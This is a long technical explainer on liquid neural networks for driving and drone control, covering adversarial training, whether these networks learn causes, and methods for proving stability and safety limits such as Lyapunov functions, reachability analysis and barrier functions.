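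These results cast doubt on any ranking based on one trained network per architecture, including the one from 2023. They don't prove that the 2023 ranking was wrong, because the task and settings differed. A better approach is to train at least five networks of each type, run them all in a closed-loop simulator, and report the spread. Because real flights are expensive, researchers could fly only the best networks, provided every architecture gets the same number of attempts.

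### Training against the worst case

All the tests so far use changes that happen by accident. An *adversarial* change is calculated to make the network fail. The fast gradient sign method works out whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel in an image would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the harmful direction.

A simplified steering controller shows why image changes chosen to cause harm are so much worse than random noise. Suppose the curvature is a weighted sum of the 46,800 numbers in an image from Hasani's test car, and every weight is either plus or minus 0.0000001 per metre per brightness level. Shifting every number by 2 levels out of 255 in the harmful direction changes the curvature by 0.0094 per metre, enough to steer a car that was going straight into a bend with a radius of 107 metres. If the directions are random, most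 of the effects cancel, and the typical change is about 200 times smaller.

*Adversarial training* generates such changes during training and makes the network learn from them:

minimise the average over all examples of max L(f(x + μ), y), with no element of μ larger than ε

Here *L* is the error, *f* the network, *x* the image, *y* the correct output and μ the change to the image. The network trains on the worst image near each training image instead of the training image itself.

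Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested adversarial training on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised the gestures that switch following on and off. Across seven test scenarios, it misread 2 gestures after ordinary training and 2 after adversarial training with ε = 1. After adversarial training with ε = 2, a change to the input that people can't see, it misread 18.

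The second network turned distances from a laser scanner into movement commands. The researchers generalised adversarial training so that the network had to avoid moving forwards for whole sets of scans with an obstacle close ahead. Stricter levels covered larger sets, and a mathematical bound on the network's output guaranteed the result:

| Safety level | Accuracy on validation scans | Scenarios completed |
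|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a guarantee completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forwards with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The networks with a guarantee were immune to this attack. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while moving forwards, in situations close to those the guarantee covered. Seven scenarios are a small test, but the pattern makes sense because training a network not to move forwards near obstacles also tends to stop it from doing so in narrow hallways, where it needs to. A team that needs such a guarantee may do better to correct the network's commands from outside.

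The 2022 study by Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer methods avoid this loss of performance. For driving, they trained networks on summer and winter recordings, with ε from 0 to 8, and ran each network in the VISTA simulator 100 times each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs. At high ε, none drove safely, although a larger convolutional network and the small transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, so protection against tiny calculated changes evidently doesn't carry over to a change of season.

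Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function, one of the newer methods, improved robustness in image classification, but driving networks that used it performed worse in closed loop.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving results support their advice against it, but the gesture results are more encouraging. The most accurate ordinary network classified 94.1 per cent of new images correctly, but only 0.8 per cent of the validation images under attack. A large transformer, trained adversarially and with small disturbances to its weights, scored 88.9 and 89.7 per cent on the same two tests. Losing 5 points of accuracy to gain 89 points of robustness could be worthwhile for a robot that strangers might try to trick. However, that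 transformer had 304 million parameters, too many for anyone to study it neuron by neuron.

### Comparisons by other researchers

The driving and flight results for liquid networks come largely from one group of researchers. Other researchers have less reason to favour a particular network, so their work is useful even when the task is less relevant.

Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, compared CfCs with LSTMs on four tasks. None of them involves control, but one of their tests removed part of the input after training, much as a failing camera would:

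| Task | CfC | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits from an event camera, accuracy | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Same, with 30% of the input missing | 91.8% | 77.5% |
| Same, with 70% missing | 39.7% | 36.5% |
| Drawings as pen strokes, accuracy | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Same, with 30% of the input missing | 68.8% | 74.3% |
| Same, with 70% missing | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Handwriting, character errors | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Sepsis in hospital patients, share of cases found | 8–10% | 22% |

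(An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. The results with missing input come from a separate run of tests.)

The paper's summary describes liquid networks as significantly more robust, but the results are mixed. The CfC performed much better on the digits when data was missing, while the LSTM did better on the drawings until half the input was missing. In the sepsis test, the CfCs raised far fewer false alarms but missed at least nine in ten patients. An appendix wrongly describes the CfC's handwriting error of 12.4 as lower than 10.9. Each result comes from a single training run, and the results from Quach and colleagues show how risky it is to rely on one run.

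*Modeling system dynamics In partially-observable environments using biologically-inspired recurrent neural networks*, a diploma thesis by Stănușoiu (2025), is closer to control. Stănușoiu added LTC and CfC memory to TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. On simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking, the memory made the controller significantly more robust to sensor noise, and it performed optimally without being given any velocities. Stănușoiu compared it with the original TD-MPC2, so the results show that adding memory helps, but not whether liquid neurons are better than an LSTM. The thesis also comes from TU Wien, where Hasani wrote his, so it is only partly independent.

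Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) review the literature in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* and see significant potential for liquid networks under distribution shift. Because their review draws on the existing flight tests, it can't provide independent evidence for them, and its own case studies involve predicting human movement, damped waves and the condition of intensive-care patients. The 2023 flights and the later simulation study remain more relevant to someone choosing a controller than any of this outside work, even though the networks' own developers conducted them.

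## Judging the claim that liquid networks learn causes

In the flight tests, one liquid network, the CfC, performed much better in unfamiliar places than an LSTM. Chahine and colleagues explain this by saying that liquid networks "dynamically capture the true cause and effect of their given task". This claim goes further than any success rate, because a policy that responds only to what ought to determine its commands should keep working wherever those things are present, including in untested places.

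### Braking because the brake light is on

Recordings show which commands an expert gave, but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of what can go wrong. Two identical networks learn to drive from camera images. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded commands well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on, but when that network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes.

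A made-up example shows why training favours the light. Suppose a driver brakes 100 times in an hour of driving, recorded at 30 images a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the images where each braking starts and ends, so it makes 200 errors in 108,000 images. A policy that looks for pedestrians and misjudges one image in a hundred makes 1,080 errors.

The pedestrian makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. An *intervention*, such as switching the light on by hand to see whether the expert brakes, would expose the mistake of thinking that the light causes the braking. Recordings contain no such interventions, and de Haan and colleagues point out that inferring causes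 from observation alone is impossible in general.

De Haan and colleagues also added a false cue, the expert's previous action, to what the networks observed in simple control tasks and Atari games. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the cue lowered both the validation error and the score. The paper also cites a similar result from simulated driving, where a policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. This matters for liquid networks because their hidden state also carries information about the past.

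Their remedy relies on interventions. They train one network with randomly masked inputs, so that it can act on any guess about which inputs matter. Then they either let it act under different masks and compare the rewards, or ask the expert about situations where the masks lead to different actions. In their tests, the method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

### What a dynamic causal model is

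Neuroscientists introduced dynamic causal models (DCMs) in 2003 to work out from brain scans how regions of the brain influence one another. Structural causal models, the more common tool, represent causes as arrows that never form a loop. *Effective connectivity* explains that this doesn't suit the brain, where almost every region both influences others and responds to them. A simple DCM allows such feedback:

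dx/dt = (K + I · B)x + C · I

Here *x* is the activity of the regions and *I* is an input, such as a picture shown to the person in the scanner. *K* contains the fixed influences between regions, *B* describes how the input changes those influences, and *C* is the input's direct effect on each region. (Most papers write *K* as *A*, but *A* already stands for the reversal potential in the LTC equation.) The equation is called bilinear because it contains the product of *I* and *x*.

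For a single region with K = −1, B = −0.5 and C = 1, an input of 2 gives dx/dt = −2x + 2. The activity moves towards 1 with a time constant of half a second. Without the input, it returns to 0 with a time constant of one second. The input therefore changes both the speed and the resting value, as it does in a liquid neuron. If *f* is just w · I, the LTC equation is identical to a DCM with K = −1/τ, B = −w and C = wA.

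But neuroscientists draw causal conclusions by choosing the stimuli and comparing rival accounts of which brain region influences which, not from the equation itself. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes DCM as a Bayesian framework for fitting and comparing causal models, and *Kernel Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) describes it as a way to infer effects under experimental stimuli. A pilot who flies a drone to a chair is not running an experiment to separate the chair's effect from that of the trees behind it.

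### The 2021 theorem

Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, argue that an LTC is a dynamic causal model. Their proposition requires *f* to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it can change. Chahine and colleagues later gave a longer list of conditions: *f* must also be bounded and monotonically increasing, so that it stays between fixed limits and never falls as its input grows. A sigmoid satisfies all three. The proof has two steps:

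1. **The solution is unique.** From the same starting state and with the same inputs, the network always follows the same path, so its past determines its future. This follows from a standard theorem about differential equations.
2. **The coefficients B and C exist.** Vorbach and colleagues take f = tanh(Vx + WI + b), where *V*, *W* and *b* are trained. Differentiating the LTC's rate of change with respect to the input, at x = 0, gives C = W(1 − f²)A. Differentiating with respect to both the input and the state gives B = −W(1 − f²)(1 + 2fV(A − x)).

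Both coefficients depend on trained weights, so training can adjust how the input affects the neurons and the connections between them. Vorbach and colleagues call these effects external and internal interventions. They contrast the LTC with the neural differential equation, which has no input term in the form they analyse.

They then extend the claim to training. Because the solution is unique, software can trace the network's path backwards to compute the gradients. They conclude that training an LTC on demonstrations can produce a causal model.

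### The simulated drone flights

To test the theory, Vorbach and colleagues trained drones in AirSim, Microsoft's flight simulator. The drones had to fly to a red cube less than 25 metres away, follow a moving target, or "hike" along a series of markers. Software with access to the free space in the scene planned the demonstration flights.

They compared the NCP, which uses LTC neurons, with an LSTM, an ODE-RNN, a CT-GRU (a continuous-time version of the GRU) and a convolutional network (CNN) without memory. All had a similar number of trained parameters. The training data came from clear weather only. These are the success rates over 50 flights:

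| Task and conditions | NCP | CT-GRU | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, clear | 48% | 40% | 24% | 18% | 36% |
| Fixed target, fog | 40% | 8% | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| Fixed target, light rain | 52% | 60% | 22% | 18% | 32% |
| Fixed target, heavy rain | 60% | 32% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Fixed target, occluded | 32% | 28% | 20% | 24% | 4% |
| Moving target, clear | 78% | 38% | 66% | 52% | 50% |
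| Moving target, fog | 52% | 36% | 62% | 42% | 42% |
| Moving target, light rain | 84% | 48% | 56% | 62% | 54% |
| Moving target, heavy rain | 54% | 42% | 44% | 44% | 28% |
| Hiking, clear | 30% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The NCP did best in eight of the ten conditions. Its lead in hiking is too large to be due to chance (the intervals are 19 to 44 per cent for the NCP and 1 to 13 per cent for the ODE-RNN). With a fixed target in clear weather, however, its lead over the CT-GRU may be due to chance, because the intervals overlap (35 to 61 per cent for the NCP and 28 to 54 per cent for the CT-GRU).

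The paper claims that only LTC-based models can complete the tasks in closed loop. This claim is too strong, because the LSTM caught the moving target in two flights out of three, and the NCP missed the fixed target in more than half of its flights. The paper also reports that every model did worse in heavy rain, but the NCP's success rate with a fixed target rose from 48 to 60 per cent.

Open-loop scores again predicted flight performance poorly. In the hiking task, the ODE-RNN had the best validation score in the forest but completed only 4 per cent of its flights. Either causal confusion or ordinary compounding errors could produce such a gap. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the researchers didn't plant a false cue that a confused network would follow. Like the later real flights, it also doesn't separate the effect of the liquid neurons from that of the NCP's sparse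 wiring.

### The theorem applies equally to a confused network

Suppose an LTC neuron makes a car brake and has two inputs, *p* for a pedestrian and *l* for the brake light, each 0 or 1:

f = σ(u · p + v · l − 5)

The neuron responds to the pedestrian when u = 10 and v = 0, and to the light when u = 0 and v = 10. Both versions count as dynamic causal models because the theorem's conditions concern the form of the equation, whatever the weights. Training sets the weights to fit the recordings, and in the example above the light fits better.

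This gap is easy to miss because "intervention" has two meanings. For de Haan and colleagues, an intervention sets a variable by hand, which cuts its link to its usual causes, whereas in the theorem an external intervention is just an input that affects a neuron. Computing gradients accurately doesn't help either, since training is just as likely to teach the network to rely on the light.

An LTC is a causal model of itself, in the sense that if an engineer holds one neuron at a fixed value, the equations correctly predict how the others respond. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) shows that, under certain conditions, one can turn differential equations into causal models of what happens in the long run under interventions. But the variables in an LTC are neurons rather than things on the road, such as pedestrians. *Simulation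 Intelligence* (2021) accepts that LTCs are causal models but cautions that, unlike structural causal models, they don't make assumptions and confounders explicit. This matters in the brake-light example, where the whole problem is a confounder.

### Other recurrent networks have similar terms

The same two-step proof works for a CT-RNN with the same *f*, whose equation also has a unique solution. With V = 1, W = 2, b = 0.5 and A = 1, at x = 0 and I = 0, the coefficients are:

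| Neuron | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| CT-RNN | −1.45 | 1.57 |
| LTC | −3.03 | 1.57 |

The input changes the LTC's internal influences more strongly, but both neurons have both kinds of term. Even the neural differential equation has them once it receives an input. Hasani and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the original LTC paper that their equation "might resemble" a DCM. They also explained that a DCM approximates a general system driven by inputs, a description that fits almost any smooth recurrent network. Razzaq and colleagues rank LTCs as less expressive than fully general neural differential equations, so the LTC's form doesn't let it represent causes that those networks can't.

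Gated networks are similar too. At each step, a GRU changes its state *h* by z(g − h), where *z* is a gate that depends on the input and *g* is a proposed new state. An LTC synapse contributes f(A − x). Both contain a product of the input and the state. Vorbach and colleagues concede that an LSTM's gates can be counted as "an implicit intervention", but say that a direct proof isn't feasible because LSTMs have no direct relation to DCMs. Conversely, *Liquid Gated Attention* obtains an input-driven gate by solving the LTC equation. GRUs and LSTMs work in discrete steps, but a policy can mistake a brake light for a cause in either discrete or continuous time.

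The theorem is about the LTC's differential equation, so it also doesn't cover the CfC, the network that flew best. The NCP, which the theorem does cover, did no better than the LSTM on the campus lawn.

### Saliency maps and the authors' reply

Vorbach and colleagues also rely on saliency maps, in which only the NCP consistently attended to the target. But they used VisualBackProp, which leaves out the control network, so the maps can't show what caused a command. Chahine and colleagues describe real flights in which the LSTM's perception head detected the chair but the drone flew elsewhere. They also found that changing the training images improved the maps of every network, so a good map may result more from the training data than from the type of neuron.

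The researchers answer doubts about causality by citing the networks' performance as evidence. They write that they were mainly interested in whether a network understands its task, rather than in causality in the abstract. They add that traditional causal methods need either a known task structure or only a few variables, and camera images offer neither.

The researchers say that a network with causal understanding would command forward flight because the task requires it, not because the images show the drone already moving forward. It would also base the drone's motion on the chair, rather than on anything else that correlates with the pilot's commands. They report that almost all the networks avoided the mistake about forward motion, thanks to the altered and artificial training images. That mistake is the drone's version of the brake light problem, so avoiding it can't be credited to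 the liquid neurons in particular.

The remaining test, changed scenery, is a fair one. A network that steered by particular trees in the training wood would fail on a brick patio, so the CfC's success there is evidence that it didn't depend heavily on them. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy must rely only on true causes to be as robust as possible. But robustness doesn't prove that a network relies on causes, because it can be robust for other reasons.

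### Better regularisation as a rival explanation

*Regularisation* is anything that restricts how freely a network fits its training data. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023), from the same laboratory, suggests that CfCs regularise themselves. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert players of two Atari games and an expert controller for a simulated running robot, then changed the conditions. In the game they analysed most closely, CfCs did best under this distribution shift, especially when their recurrent weights had low rank, which limits the number of independent patterns the memory can carry. Random sparsity made the networks less robust.

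They found three differences after training:

- **Weaker amplification.** CfCs had a lower spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the recurrent weights can magnify a disturbance in one step. In a simple recurrent network, a norm of 0.9 shrinks a disturbance to at most 35 per cent of its size after ten steps, while a norm of 1.1 could let it grow to 2.6 times its size.
- **Shorter memory.** The influence of earlier inputs faded much faster in CfCs than in LSTMs.
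- **Simpler activity.** The activity of CfC neurons varied in fewer independent directions.

These differences could explain why a CfC is robust to glare or fog even if it hasn't learned what causes what. They are mostly just correlated with robustness, although the researchers did set the rank directly. The explanations also overlap. A network with a short memory has less opportunity to copy its past commands, so regularisation could itself prevent some causal confusion. Tumma and colleagues repeat the claim that liquid networks learn "provably causal" representations, but their explanation of the robustness doesn't depend on it.

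Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024) found in *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* that network size was the strongest factor in how well vision models generalised in closed loop, whatever their architecture. They didn't study small recurrent controllers, but the result shows that robustness can improve without an equation that resembles a DCM.

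### An experiment that could separate the two

The most defensible version of the causal claim is that, when a real cause and a false cue fit the recordings about equally well, the liquid equation makes training prefer the real cause. An experiment could test this by adapting the planted cue of de Haan and colleagues:

1. Add a small lamp to the corner of every training image, with a brightness that shows the expert's previous steering command. In a control set, make the brightness random.
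2. Train an LTC network, and a CT-RNN with the same wiring, perception head and training settings. Train a second CT-RNN with extra regularisation, adjusted until its memory length and its response to small disturbances match the LTC's. Train each at least five times.
3. Replay new recordings with the lamp set to random values and everything else unchanged. The change in the steering command measures how much the network relies on the lamp.
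4. Let every network drive in closed loop with the lamp showing its own previous command.

The comparison between the LTC and the matched CT-RNN is the important one:

| Reliance on the lamp | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| LTC low, matched CT-RNN high | The liquid equation itself favours real causes |
| Both low, unregularised CT-RNN high | Regularisation is enough |
| Both high | Neither prevents causal confusion, even if both resist image noise |

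The lamp is visible in a single image, so a short memory alone wouldn't stop a network from using it. A second version without the lamp could test whether the networks copy past commands from their hidden state.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with liquid networks. De Haan and colleagues tested their planted cue on ordinary networks. Tumma and colleagues compared types of neuron and wiring, but their main experiments had no planted cue. The test with decoy chairs on the patio comes closest, but the chairs were absent from training, so no network could have learned to rely on them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Liquid AI for embodied robotics* (August 2026), still listed matched comparisons and the removal of individual gates and time constants as work to be done. They also write that liquid states don't provide counterfactual reasoning, such as working out whether the car would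 have braked if the light had been off.

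## Proving limits on what a policy can do

Test flights and simulated drives only sample the conditions a policy will meet, while a proof can cover infinitely many. The check of the small steering tree, for example, covered every position in the lane. But each proof depends on assumptions, usually about how the machine moves and how accurately it measures its surroundings, and doesn't apply where any of them is false.

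### Why bounded neurons can still steer a car off the road

The states of LTC neurons provably stay within a fixed range. *GRU-ODE-Bayes* (2019) gives a short argument that the states of a related network stay between −1 and 1. It uses the ranges of the network's gates to show that a state's rate of change is zero or negative when the state reaches 1, and zero or positive when it reaches −1, so the state can't cross either limit.

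This limits the command but not the car's position, which depends on the combined effects of all earlier commands. One of the invented policies in the first section had a curvature error of only 0.001 per metre, but the car still drifted a metre in ten seconds.

A policy with bounded commands can also make the car unstable through feedback. Suppose a car steers towards the lane centre in proportion to its offset but ignores its heading. It crosses the centre at an angle and, because it holds each command until the next image, swings out further on the other side. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) analyses a similar case, a network without recurrent connections that is coupled to its environment. Each step multiplies any deviation by the factors 1 ± √σ, where σ is the strength of the network's response. The deviation grows exponentially if σ is positive, and the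 system oscillates more and more widely if σ is negative. With σ = −0.01, the swings are about nine times as large after 450 steps. Limiting the range of the neurons doesn't remove this instability.

### Lyapunov functions

A proof about a machine's behavior has to include how the machine moves. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state of the machine a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V decreases along every path, the machine must approach the target, so the proof doesn't require calculating the paths.

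The middle rule of the small steering tree, y = −0.01d − 0.2θ, shows how this works. For small angles, each metre of driving changes the offset *d* by θ and the heading error θ by *y*. Take

V = 0.01d² + θ²

Consider a car that is d metres from the centre of the road with a heading error of θ radians, and a steering rule that changes θ by −0.01d − 0.2θ per metre travelled. When θ is small, d changes by about θ per metre, so the quantity V = 0.01d² + θ² changes by 0.02dθ + 2θ(−0.01d − 0.2θ) = −0.4θ² per metre, which is never positive. If the car starts 0.3 metres off centre with a heading error of 0.02 radians, V starts at 0.0013. Since V can't rise, 0.01d² can't exceed 0.0013, and the car never gets more than about 36 centimetres from the centre. It also can't stay parallel to the road while off centre, because the rule would turn it.

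This proof applies to the vehicle only if the road is straight, the measurements are exact and the steering responds instantly. With a constant curvature error, V can rise and the car settles slightly off centre, as it did in the first section under the policy that steers back.

For more complicated machines, a suitable V is hard to guess, so researchers train a network to find one. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) uses the loss max(0, dV/dt + γ), where γ is a small positive constant. The loss is zero only where V falls at a rate of at least γ. Training checks only sampled states, so V might still rise between them.

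Verification software can check whole regions instead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the software had to verify a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The network had 275 parameters and six inputs. The benchmark's organisers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small trained network to make the task easier. A proof therefore applies to that approximation, and extending it to a real drone would also require a limit on the approximation error.

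### Networks that forget their starting state

*Contraction* is a stronger kind of stability. If two copies of a contracting network start with hidden states *a* and *b* and receive the same inputs, then after *t* steps

distance between their states ≤ K · αᵗ · |a − b|

where *K* is a positive constant and α is at least 0 but less than 1. Suppose a flash of glare disturbs the hidden state, with K = 2 and α = 0.9. After 30 more images, at most 8 per cent of the disturbance is left. The drawback is that the network can't remember anything indefinitely, which rules out the self-exciting neuron described earlier.

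Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, build contraction into the network. At each step, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) solves an equation of the form

w = σ(Dw + Cx + Eu + b)

where *w* is the neurons' output, *x* the hidden state, *u* the input, σ a squashing function, and the other letters are trained weights. Because *w* appears on both sides, the equation may have several solutions. For a single neuron, w = tanh(0.5w) has only the solution zero, but w = tanh(3w) has three. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives a condition on the weights that ensures both contraction and a single solution.

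Enforcing such a condition during training is slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues instead calculate the weights from free parameters, using a formula whose result always satisfies the condition. In the simple network x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + u(t), one could set a = tanh(p). For any *p*, *a* stays between −1 and 1, so the network contracts and can be trained with ordinary gradient descent. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes this direct approach alongside a version that keeps the condition as a constraint.

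An REN can also have a guaranteed limit on how strongly it amplifies changes in its input. Revay and colleagues tested this on vibration recordings from an F-16 fighter jet:

| Guaranteed limit | Largest amplification found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The strictest limit almost doubles the prediction error. But two conventional networks of similar size, one of them an LSTM, amplified a small calculated disturbance by factors of 290 and 980.

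These networks only predicted vibrations. When a contracting network controls a machine, it can still destabilise it, because the network's commands affect its later inputs. Revay and colleagues avoid this for machines with a known linear model. A standard controller predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the prediction error. If the model is exact, the network's commands change the prediction and the measurement equally, so they don't affect the error, and any contracting network keeps the loop stable.

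They demonstrated this with a 500-neuron network on a simple simulated system whose commands had to stay between −5 and 5. The guarantee covers stability but not the command limit, which the optimisation enforced only for sampled disturbances.

### A penalty for unstable memory

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Gershgorin Loss Stabilizes the Recurrent Neural Network Compartment*, use a training penalty instead of a special architecture. Their network has a linear memory, dx/dt = Ax + Bu. Without input, the memory fades if every eigenvalue of the matrix *A* has a negative real part. (The eigenvalues determine how quickly the memory's basic patterns grow or fade.) The *Gershgorin loss* adds up one term for each row of *A*:

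max(0, diagonal entry + absolute values of the row's other entries + ε)

Here ε is a small positive number. A penalty of zero guarantees stability. If ε = 0.1 and the rows are (−2, 1) and (0.5, −1), the sums are −0.9 and −0.4, so the penalty is zero. With rows (−1, 3) and (0, −1), the penalty is 2.1 even though the memory is stable. The algorithm applies the penalty only when the eigenvalues show instability, to avoid restricting stable networks.

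The researchers trained a wheeled robot to steer around obstacles, using 3.2-second sequences. Validation error was almost the same with the penalty (0.095) and without it (0.094). On longer real runs, the robot trained with the penalty passed 15 of 17 obstacles, and the one trained without it passed none. An LSTM also passed 15 and a CT-RNN passed 16, so the penalty made the linear memory usable but not better than the alternatives.

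Lechner and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the closed loop is stable, because such a proof would require detailed knowledge of the environment. The theorem also applies to the differential equation, but the robot's software approximates that equation with explicit Euler steps of 16.6 milliseconds. An eigenvalue below about −120 would satisfy the theorem but make those steps diverge.

### Enclosing every possible path

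*Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state the machine can reach from a given set of starting states. If this set contains no unsafe states, the machine is safe for the period analysed.

Many tools enclose the reachable states in a simple shape at each step, and the excess builds up, which engineers call the wrapping effect. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright square makes the side 41 per cent longer. After eight such steps, the original square would be back in its starting position, but the enclosure's side would be 16 times as long.

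Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, avoid it by calculating each enclosure from the original starting states:

1. Choose a ball of starting states and simulate the path from its centre.
2. Simulate paths from random points on the ball's surface. Paths from inside the ball can't go beyond the region that the surface paths enclose.
3. At each time step, find the largest distance *m* between a sampled path and the central path.
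4. Around each sampled starting point, calculate a cap of neighbouring points whose paths should stay within μ · m of the central path, where μ is slightly more than 1.
5. Add samples until the caps provide the chosen confidence, then use μ · m as the radius of the enclosure.

The radius *r* of a cap comes from the equation

λr + Δλ · r² = μm − d

where *d* is the sampled path's distance from the central path, λ measures how strongly the path reacts to a small shift in its starting point, and Δλ is a statistical estimate of how quickly λ can change. With λ = 2, Δλ = 1, m = 1 and μ = 1.1, a sample with d = 0.8 has a cap of radius 0.14. For the sample furthest from the central path, with d = 1, the radius is only 0.05. Moving μ closer to 1 gives a tighter enclosure but smaller caps, so GoTube then needs more samples.

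A confidence level of 99 per cent is the probability that the sampling produces a valid enclosure. It doesn't mean that one drive in 100 ends in a crash. The theorem applies to each time step separately, so the confidence that the whole series of enclosures is valid may be lower. GoTube also treats the numerical solver's paths as exact.

The researchers analysed an LTC network that balances a pole on a cart. The best earlier tool could handle 0.35 seconds of motion but failed at 10 seconds, while GoTube covered all 10. For a simple car model without a neural network, GoTube covered 40 seconds of motion in an hour of computing, using 20,000 samples.

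Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the period analysed, but exponentially with the number of state variables. The largest network tested had 16 state variables. Analysing Hasani's lane-keeping controller would require at least 21, for its 19 neurons and the car's offset and heading. It would also require an equation that gives the camera image from every position, and nobody has one.

Reachability analysis can also help during training. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube to enclose the states that a trained expert policy visits, and aims to reduce how often the expert has to intervene while another policy learns.

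### Checking every input in a range

Neural network verification usually asks a narrower question: for every input in a given range, does the network's output satisfy a given condition? Suppose a tiny network calculates

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for any *x* between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one ReLU is always zero and the other is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1 and the proof is complete.

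This method is called *branch and bound*. It becomes slow because each undecided ReLU can be either active or inactive, so 30 of them give more than a billion combinations. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, saves time by using linear bounds instead of plain ranges and by running on graphics processors. Its developers report that a new technique can cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

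A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for it varied only one pixel. Tasks closer to control used much smaller networks, such as one for aircraft collision detection with 13,000 parameters and five inputs. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool completed the proof, because a tool that timed out scored zero on that task.

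Verification software can give wrong results. The competition deducted 150 points for an incorrect result and awarded 10 for a correct one. If an error could injure someone, a team should check important proofs with a second, independently developed tool.

Most of these proofs are also open-loop and, like the limits on the small steering tree, apply only to single commands. CORA, another tool in the competition, can combine a network with a model of the vehicle to check, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance for a set time. This is also reachability analysis, so it depends on an accurate model.

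### Correcting unsafe commands

A barrier function avoids the need to analyse the whole policy. It calculates the safety margin *b*, which is non-negative in safe states, and limits how quickly a command may reduce it:

db/dt ≥ −p · b

With p = 1 per second, a margin of 3 metres may shrink by at most 3 metres per second. The permitted rate decreases as the margin shrinks, so the margin never falls below zero.

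Suppose a robot must stay 2 metres from a stationary obstacle and is 5 metres away, so b = 3. The policy commands 4 metres per second straight towards the obstacle, and the barrier reduces this to 3. If the policy keeps commanding 4, the robot slows down and approaches the 2-metre limit without crossing it.

Now suppose the sensor always measures the distance as 1 metre too long. The robot is still 5 metres away, but the barrier calculates a margin of 4 metres and lets the full 4 metres per second through:

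| Time | Distance, exact sensor | Permitted speed | Distance, sensor 1 m too long | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 5.0 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 3.1 m | 1.1 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 2.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 2.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.2 m/s |

The robot crosses the limit after 1.4 seconds, while the software still calculates a margin of 1 metre. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee applies only to the measured distance. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 1 metre, they can subtract 1 metre from every measurement. This makes the robot unnecessarily cautious when the sensor instead measures 1 metre too short, because it then stops 4 metres from the obstacle.

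The robot in this example can change its speed instantly. A car controls its acceleration, so the barrier has to act earlier. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, applying the rule twice gives

acceleration ≤ p₁p₂b − (p₁ + p₂)v

where *v* is the speed. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, a margin of 3 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second, the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. The theorem applies only if the car starts slowly enough, here at no more than 3 metres per second.

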